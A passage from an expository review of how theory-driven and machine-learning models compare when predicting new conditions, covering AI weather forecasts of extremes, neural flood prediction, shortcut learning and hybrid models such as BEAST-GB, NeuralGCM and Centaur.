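The physical ensemble missed so many records partly because its forecasts were too close together. A standard statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, removed most of the misses. The networks still gave more accurate probabilities than the corrected ensemble.

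The ranking depends partly on what counts as the true weather. Observations do not cover the whole globe, so researchers use reconstructions that combine them with a physical model. One reconstruction had 622,799 heat records in 2022 and another had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The two networks had trained on the second, and Wessel and colleagues used it for their main results. The physical ensemble gave better probabilities for records than the networks at some lead times when the first was used instead. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the main results, and the networks improved on the physical ensemble by 7 to 19 per cent. The study covers one year and one variable, so it does not overturn the finding on wind.

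It also leaves open whether the networks can extrapolate, because a global network may have trained on similar conditions elsewhere. A temperature of 40 degrees breaks records in London but is ordinary on a summer day in Baghdad. According to Zhang and colleagues, GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because the storm resembled past extremes in other regions. A stricter test is to remove the extremes from the training data for every region. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes such a test, in which a network trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most intense class.

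Networks trained on ordinary data, which include strong cyclones, have mixed results. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) compares ensembles on storms from 2025. FGN, the network behind WeatherNext2, forecast storm positions better than the physical ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms. But both networks tested underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while the physical model came closer. The historical reconstruction that supplied most of the networks' training data also understates cyclone winds, so they may have learned this error from the data rather than failed to extrapolate.

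### Unmeasured rivers and extreme floods

Neural networks have a stronger record in predicting river flow. Process-based models represent a river basin as a set of stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater, with rules for how water moves between them. Hydrologists usually have to calibrate their parameters to past measurements from each river, and many rivers have none. The main data-driven alternative is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which updates an internal memory with each day's weather.

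*Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) reports that a network trained on many basins was more accurate than leading hydrological models, even when only the network was predicting out of sample. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach worldwide. In basins without measurements, its forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as a leading global system's same-day estimates, or more reliable. The paper's preprint, *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023), reports that an early-warning service based on the model covered more than 80 countries. Networks of this type remain the state of the art for the task, according to *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026).

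When these networks predict an unmeasured river, they have two advantages that Andrews and colleagues' learners lacked with a new subject pool. They train on hundreds of basins, so a new one probably resembles several in the training data. They also receive descriptions of each basin, such as its soil, slope and vegetation. As in the earlier example of a missing variable, recording what makes the rivers different turns much of a mechanism shift into a covariate shift.

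Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) tested how neural networks predict floods larger than any in their training data. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, they trained networks on 196 Swiss basins and then gave them rainfall of an intensity that statisticians expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. They measured flow in millimetres a day, which is the depth of water that a day's flow would make if spread over the basin.

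The network's design puts a ceiling on its predictions. Its last step multiplies 64 internal values by fixed weights and adds the results to a constant. Each internal value lies between −1 and 1, so the prediction can never exceed the constant plus the sum of the weights' sizes, whatever the rainfall. This ceiling was 73 millimetres, but the network's predictions rose no higher than 60, even when the researchers gave it 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days. A larger network and more varied data raised these limits but did not remove them.

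| Training data | Internal values | Ceiling (mm a day) | Highest prediction (mm a day) | Highest flow in the training data (mm a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss basins | 64 | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| Swiss basins | 256 | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| Swiss and US basins | 256 | 194 | 110 | 299 |

The last column shows that, as well as failing to extrapolate, the first network could not reproduce floods in its own training data. Those data contained 66 days with flows above its ceiling, about 0.01 per cent of the total, so errors on those days added little to the average squared error. In bias-variance terms, the network had a large bias in the rare cases that matter most for flood defence. Baste and colleagues tried other training objectives, which only partly reduced the problem.

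The network also responded implausibly to heavier rain. In the three basins with the strongest flows, the once-in-300-years rain was 39 per cent heavier than the once-in-50-years rain, but the predicted peak rose by only 6 per cent. Hydrologists usually expect flow to rise by a larger percentage than rain, because soaked ground absorbs less water. A hybrid, in which the network sets the parameters of a process-based model, predicted a rise of 51 per cent. The rain was hypothetical, so neither prediction can be checked against a measured flood.

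The ceiling was not apparent from average scores. Hydrologists grade predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow. On later years with ordinary weather, the median score was 0.84 for the network, 0.79 for the hybrid and 0.50 for an established process-based model.

Networks have done better in tests on real floods. Frame and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Baste and colleagues, withheld the highest flows in US basins from training. On the most extreme floods, the network was more accurate than one simple process-based model and slightly less accurate than another. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) found that hybrids and networks performed similarly in most cases, but in the most extreme ones the hybrids had slightly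 lower errors and predicted higher peaks. Levelling off is a real defect, but it has not made networks clearly worse than the theory-driven alternatives on the floods observed so far.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong mechanism

A flexible model can predict well because of something peculiar to its training conditions, and this is harder to notice than a performance ceiling, which is easy to find once someone looks for it. The networks that outperformed psychological theories of risky choice may be an example. Their training data came from an online data set that *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes as containing over 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 problems.

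*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained on data from online participants with models trained on laboratory experiments. In problems where one gamble is better on any reasonable view, such as a 50 per cent chance of $12 against a 50 per cent chance of $10, online participants' choices were consistently closer to an even split than one would expect. Thomas and colleagues suspected that these participants chose more randomly. When they added structured noise to a network trained on laboratory data, it predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on the online data.

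Suppose 95 per cent of attentive people take the better of two gambles, and a fifth of online answers are random. The share who take it online is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 per cent. A network that learns to predict 86 per cent will be accurate for new online participants but nine points too low for attentive ones. Testing it on held-out data from the same website cannot expose this error, because those data also contain random answers. Some of the network's lead over the theories may therefore reflect how people behave in online studies rather than how they weigh risks. Thomas and colleagues needed a theory of the noise to separate the two.

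Planetary orbits are a cleaner case because everyone agrees on the mechanism. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict orbits and tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which a planet twice as far from its star feels a quarter of the force. Their test gives a trained network a small amount of information about a new task and examines how it extrapolates. The network predicted orbits very accurately. But when it had to predict forces, a computer search for the formula behind its answers found a nonsensical law. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the network was about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and was trained on up to 20 billion tokens. A shortage of data is therefore an unlikely explanation.

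For example, suppose a planet on a circular orbit moves through 60 degrees between observations. Its horizontal position goes 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. From the third value on, each value is the previous one minus the one before that. This rule forecasts the orbit perfectly without involving force. It would fail if the star became heavier, because the planet would leave that circle. A forecaster who uses the rule, like Haavelmo's driver with the throttle-speed curve, has no reason to learn more while conditions stay the same.

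The test orbits obeyed the same law as the training orbits, so whatever shortcut the network found was adequate for predicting them. But the underlying mechanism matters for new tasks. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that scored better on their test did better after retraining on tasks that depend on the same mechanism.

### Which changes favour which models

Theory has its clearest advantage when the inputs are new and the theory relates them to the old ones, as with unfamiliar lotteries or McFadden's railway. When the inputs stay the same and only the people change, neither kind of model has shown much advantage, because a theory fitted to one country's answers predicts another country's tastes as badly as a random forest does. Flexible models do best when they have been trained on many domains, the new domain falls within the range of those domains, and the inputs describe how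 the domains differ, as with unmeasured rivers.

The quality of the theory also matters. The equations for air movement are the same everywhere, but process-based river models simplify the ground beneath each basin and must be recalibrated for each one. This may be why physical models are still competitive in weather forecasting but have fallen behind in hydrology. For extremes, a network's design and training objective seem to matter as much as whether a model is data-driven or theory-driven. WeatherNext2 predicts record heat better than the physical ensemble, but the same family of models still underestimates cyclone winds.

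Several further comparisons could refine these conclusions. The lottery models were trained mostly on a single pool and the river networks on hundreds of basins, so the two results are hard to compare. Training each learner on 43 pools and testing it on the 44th would show how much of the theories' advantage remains when the training data are varied. For weather, researchers could retrain the newer ensembles on data that exclude the worst heatwaves worldwide, and test them over several years on wind and rain as well as heat. The river studies need more real floods larger than any in the training data, and both kinds of model need to receive the same measurements.

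The largest gap in the evidence concerns policy changes, where theorists claim the most. Todd and Wolpin predicted the effects of a school subsidy without data on families who received it, but they did not test a flexible learner on the same task. Gechter and colleagues made a rare direct comparison, using data on cash transfers, and their results favoured structural models. In a stronger test, teams would fit both kinds of model to the same data from before a policy change, register their forecasts, and compare them with the results of a randomised experiment.

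## Models that combine theory with flexible learning

Modellers can also combine theory with a flexible learner in hybrid models, which Liang describes as part economic theory and part black box. Many theories explain only part of the path from inputs to outcomes, so a learner can supply some of the rest. A theory of demand, for example, may explain how people switch between similar products but not how to measure similarity. In a study that Liang reviews, Compiani and colleagues used neural networks to measure similarity from product images and text, and their demand model then predicted new choices more accurately.

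Even a partly wrong theory can help a learner, because it leaves less to learn from the data. Suppose an outcome equals 6x plus noise of variance 1, with values of x spaced evenly between 0 and 1. A flexible learner divides this range into equal intervals and predicts the average outcome in each. More intervals mean less bias but more variance. A theory predicts 5x, and a hybrid fits the learner only to the difference between the outcome and the theory's prediction. The table gives the expected squared error in excess of the noise, with the best number of intervals in each case.

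| Model | 100 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Theory alone (5x) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Learner alone | 0.127 | 0.006 |
| Learner correcting the theory 5x | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| Learner correcting the theory −6x | 0.201 | 0.009 |

With 100 cases, the learner needs eight intervals on its own but only three when it starts from 5x, which reduces both bias and variance. With 10,000 cases, the theory makes little difference. The last row shows that starting from a theory with the wrong sign makes the learner's task harder.

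### Theory's predictions as inputs

One way to build a hybrid is to calculate what the theory predicts for each case and give this to the learner as an extra input. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, did this for choices between gambles. Their theory, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), assumes that people compare gambles partly by expected value and partly by imagining possible outcomes. A person prefers gamble A to gamble B when

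(best estimate of A − best estimate of B) + (imagined value of A − imagined value of B) + noise > 0

Suppose A pays $10 for certain and B pays $44 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. B has the higher expected value, at $11, but A pays more in three out of four imagined draws. In BEAST, the imagined draws can also be biased, for example by treating all outcomes as equally likely.

The hybrid, BEAST-GB, uses gradient boosting. According to a 2024 preprint of the paper, its inputs include the prizes and probabilities, simple quantities such as the difference in expected values, and features that reflect BEAST's assumptions, such as the chance that one gamble turns out better than the other. BEAST's own prediction is also an input.

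BEAST-GB won CPC18, an open competition to predict human choices. Entrants had data on 210 choice tasks and had to predict choices in 60 new ones. The organisers chose the new tasks and collected the responses only after announcing the competition, so nobody could tune a model to them. All but one of the 20 entries used at least some behavioural theory. Completeness, measured here against random guessing, was 92.6 per cent for BEAST-GB and 88.9 per cent for BEAST alone, so most of the accuracy came from the theory.

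Plonsky and colleagues then tested whether theory still helps when data are plentiful, using the large data set that Peterson and colleagues had collected. They compared BEAST-GB with one of the best neural networks from the earlier work.

| Model | Training tasks | Squared error × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | About 9,000 | 1.13 |
| BEAST-GB | 176 | 1.11 |
| BEAST-GB | About 9,000 | 0.842 |
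| BEAST-GB without BEAST's prediction | About 9,000 | 0.856 |
| BEAST-GB without the features reflecting its assumptions | About 9,000 | 0.877 |
| BEAST-GB without either | About 9,000 | 0.915 |

BEAST-GB needed only 2 per cent of the training data to match the network. With all the data, BEAST's own prediction no longer made a significant difference, but the features that reflect its assumptions still did.

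The last row complicates the comparison with the network. Without any input from BEAST, the boosting model keeps about three quarters of its lead, so that much of the lead must come from the learning algorithm, its tuning or the simple features. Plonsky and colleagues also took the network's score from the earlier publication and did not retune the network.

BEAST alone predicted badly on a third data set, which He, Analytis and Bhatia had assembled from 15 experimental contexts. Its completeness was only 36 per cent, partly because it gives expected values too much weight for these experiments. BEAST-GB reached 94.8 per cent, slightly above the best version of prospect theory at 93.8 per cent. BEAST still ranked the tasks well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between its predictions and people's choices, and a learner can correct predictions that are in the right order but on the wrong scale.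 Such correction is useful because modellers may not know which theory suits their data. Agassi and Plonsky point out that prospect theory won this large comparison of theories, while versions of BEAST won two competitions.

Plonsky and colleagues also trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the contexts and tested it on the fifteenth. Its completeness averaged 85.3 per cent. Some tasks appeared in several contexts, so the choices people made in one context could be used to forecast their choices in another. BEAST-GB's error was 10 per cent lower than this forecast's, and none of the 53 behavioural theories in the comparison did as well. The forecast was somewhat disadvantaged because a small group's choices contain chance variation that a model smooths out. Even so, the result contrasts with the poor performance of random forests on unfamiliar lotteries in Andrews and colleagues' study. The difference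 may be due to BEAST or to the more varied training data.

### A learner for what the theory leaves out

A modeller can also keep the theory's equation and add a flexible term to it. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, did this with the logit model. They write the measurable part of each option's utility as

V = β₁ × time + β₂ × cost + β₃ × frequency + r(other variables)

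where r is a neural network and frequency is the interval between departures. Fitting estimates the β's and the network together. The β's keep their usual meaning because time, cost and frequency do not enter the network, which handles variables such as income, age and the purpose of the trip.

Sifringer and colleagues tested the model on a Swiss survey about a proposed high-speed underground train. For each model, the table gives the typical (geometric mean) probability it assigned to the option people chose in the test data, and the price of a minute of travel time that its coefficients imply. The paper reports the inverse of this price.

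| Model | Typical probability of the actual choice | Francs a traveller would pay to save a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logit | 45% | 1.93 |
| Logit with all the variables | 48% | 1.25 |
| Logit with a neural term | 54% | 1.06 |

The neural term clearly improved the predictions, but most of the change in the value of time came from the extra variables, which an ordinary logit can also use. The true value is unknown, so the better fit does not prove that 1.06 is more accurate. Part of the gain in predictive accuracy may come from leakage of the kind Hillel found, since each respondent answered about several trips.

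On a smaller survey with 1,376 usable answers, the hybrid predicted better than logit only when it kept the experts' full equation. It overfitted when Sifringer and colleagues moved most of the experts' variables into the network, so the equation acted as a regulariser.

### Theory as a starting point

Theory can also provide a network's initial weights. The method in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* has three steps:

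1. Invent about 100,000 choice problems and calculate BEAST's prediction for each.
2. Train a network to reproduce these predictions.
3. Continue training on real human choices, in very small steps.

The small steps keep the weights close to those that reproduce the theory, much as a penalty on the distance from prior beliefs would.

On data from an earlier competition with 60 training problems, the squared error was 0.0739 for an ordinary network, 0.0099 for BEAST and 0.0053 for the pretrained network. Pretraining helped less when there was more training data. In the larger data set, it cut the error from 0.039 to 0.016 with about 100 training problems, but with about 10,000 the errors were almost the same, at 0.00945 with pretraining and 0.00947 without.

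### Physical equations with learned parts

Weather and climate models use well-established equations for large-scale air movement, but clouds and other small processes fall between the points of the model's grid, so modellers usually represent them with approximate rules. NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces these rules with a neural network and solves the large-scale equations with a conventional program called the dynamical core. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025), the network learns the difference between the core's output and a reconstruction of past weather, over periods from six hours to five days. Kochkov and colleagues found that NeuralGCM's forecasts up to 15 days ahead were about as accurate as those of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble.

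A newer version uses a physical law to calculate rain and snow. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) describes how the core calculates precipitation minus evaporation from the water in each column of air, while the network predicts evaporation. If the difference is 3 millimetres and the network predicts 2 millimetres of evaporation, precipitation is 5 millimetres. The law keeps precipitation and evaporation consistent, but it cannot correct the network's errors, so if predicted evaporation is 1 millimetre too high, precipitation is too.

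The equations also do not guarantee that the whole model behaves physically. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026), which compares NeuralGCM with conventional climate models, holds average surface pressure fixed to keep the simulations stable. The version in the 2025 benchmark also has no input for greenhouse gases, so warming can affect it only through the sea temperatures and sea ice that researchers supply. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) therefore connects NeuralGCM to a separate physical model of radiation to study the direct effects of extra carbon dioxide.

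Researchers can also replace a single rule in an existing climate model. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports better rainfall variability after a neural network replaced the rule for deep convection, the rising air that produces thunderstorms.

### Centaur, a model with little built-in theory

Centaur takes nearly the opposite approach to BEAST-GB, because no psychological theory determines the form of its predictions. Binz and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1, a general language model with 70 billion parameters, and continued its training on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices.

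*Centaur: A model without a theory*, a 2025 critique, reports that Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues also tested it on a task whose cover story was changed from spaceships to magic carpets, a gambling task with three options instead of the original two, and a test of logical reasoning, which the training experiments did not cover. Centaur predicted people's answers well in all three, while smaller models and language models without the extra training did so less consistently.

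Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's choices by understanding the tasks. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, a 2025 preprint, reports that Centaur still outperformed cognitive models when the researchers removed the task description and left only the participant's earlier choices. When they removed the earlier choices instead, it did worse than cognitive models on some tasks. People often repeat themselves, so someone who has pressed the left button on eight of the last ten trials will probably press it again, whatever the task. Such habits are a real part of behaviour, but a model that relies on them cannot predict how people will respond when the task changes. A fairer comparison would add a term for repetition to each cognitive model.

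Other critics tested Centaur's own behaviour. O'Grady (2025), reporting in *Science*, describes complaints that Centaur recalls far more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. Binz and colleagues had instead tested whether people respond more slowly when Centaur's predictions are less certain. Musslick (2025) assesses Centaur as a substitute for human participants. This is a harder task than prediction because the model must respond to its own earlier choices rather than a real person's.

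Binz and colleagues answer part of this criticism in the original paper. They call for further work to turn Centaur into a theory, and they show how it can help to build one. They first used a language model to generate a simple strategy for how people choose between two products using expert ratings. The strategy's misfit, measured by AIC, was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. They then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy did not. These choices suggested that people weigh two rules together instead of switching between them, and a model with this change scored 71.7. Centaur therefore helped them find a readable model that fits as well as Centaur does. This does not answer the shortcut objection, and the tests with new tasks do not fully answer it either, because Centaur could still use each participant's earlier choices.

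### How a hybrid can go wrong

A wrong theory can bias a hybrid model, and how much depends on how the theory and the learner are combined. A learner that receives the theory's prediction as an input can rescale or ignore it, as BEAST-GB did where BEAST failed. A learner that starts from the theory's weights can move away from them if it has enough data. But if the theory fixes part of the equation, the learner may have no way to correct that part. In Sifringer and colleagues' model, the network cannot correct a wrong assumption that every minute of travel matters equally, because travel time is not one of its inputs. Even when a learner can correct the theory within the range of the training data, it has no data to correct it outside that range.

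Liang describes a safeguard by Fessler and Kasy, who average the theory's estimate with an unrestricted one, giving the theory more weight the better it fits the data. The data determine the amount of shrinkage, as in the James-Stein estimator, but the method cannot protect against a theory that fits the old data and fails under a new policy.

The opposite danger is that the flexible part absorbs effects that the theory's parameters should measure. Suppose the true effect of price on utility is −1, and price enters both the equation and the network. A coefficient of −0.4 with a network slope of −0.6 then gives the same predictions as a coefficient of −1 with a slope of zero, so the coefficient is no longer identified.

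Sifringer and colleagues measured this with simulated choices, where they knew the true coefficients. The correct equation included an interaction between two variables, and the ordinary logit left that interaction out.

| Model | Average error in price coefficient | Average error in a second coefficient | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 6% | 14% | −94 |
| Ordinary logit | 27% | 27% | −123 |
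| Neural term with the same inputs as the equation | 60% | 74% | −108 |
| Neural term with separate inputs | 7% | 15% | −97 |

The hybrid with shared inputs predicted better than ordinary logit but estimated the coefficients much worse, so its accuracy on test data did not reveal the poor estimates. Using separate inputs solved this problem here. Separate inputs work less well when the two sets are strongly correlated, and they prevent the network from finding interactions, such as price mattering less to richer travellers. The modeller must rely on theory to decide that such interactions are unimportant.

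### Whether the theory brings the gain

A hybrid that beats a theory may have had more tuning, and one that beats a neural network may have used a better learning algorithm. To isolate the theory's contribution, researchers need to remove the theory or replace it with another while keeping the learner, the data and the amount of tuning the same. Plonsky and colleagues removed BEAST's prediction from BEAST-GB in CPC18, and the error more than doubled. On the tasks with known odds and no feedback, they replaced BEAST's prediction with that of a version of prospect theory, and completeness fell from 90 to 67 per cent. This is good evidence that the content of the theory mattered on those tasks.

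A fair comparison also requires fitting the theory to the data. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) make this comparison in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, using a game in which people see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge which others follow it too. For example, most people who see 60, 80, 10 and 30 would expect 20 to follow the rule. The theory is a Bayesian model with 5,084 possible rules, such as "multiples of 10". Lake and colleagues pretrained a network on examples generated from this model, then trained it on human answers to 178 sets of numbers. The table shows how well each model predicted answers to 51 new sets.

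| Model | Log-likelihood | Correlation with human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | −31,333 | 0.66 |
| Network trained only on the theory's examples | −31,436 | 0.65 |
| Network trained only on human answers | −31,465 | 0.54 |
| Bayesian model refitted to human answers | −28,737 | 0.78 |
| Network trained on both | −28,158 | 0.81 |

The network needed both stages. But the refitted Bayesian model achieved 82 per cent of the hybrid's improvement over the original theory, so most of that improvement came from fitting human answers rather than from using a neural network. The refitted model was itself close to a hybrid, because it had more than 500,000 free parameters and started from the theory's values. The network trained only on human answers was a weak baseline, because it had 30 million parameters and little data. A smaller or better regularised network might have done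 better.

Another control would be to pretrain the same network on an equal number of examples from a deliberately wrong theory. If that helped as much, the benefit would come from learning the task's format, not from the theory. Researchers should run these controls under new conditions as well as on held-out cases. For BEAST-GB, they would repeat the test on the fifteenth context, first with BEAST's inputs removed and then with prospect theory's predictions in their place.
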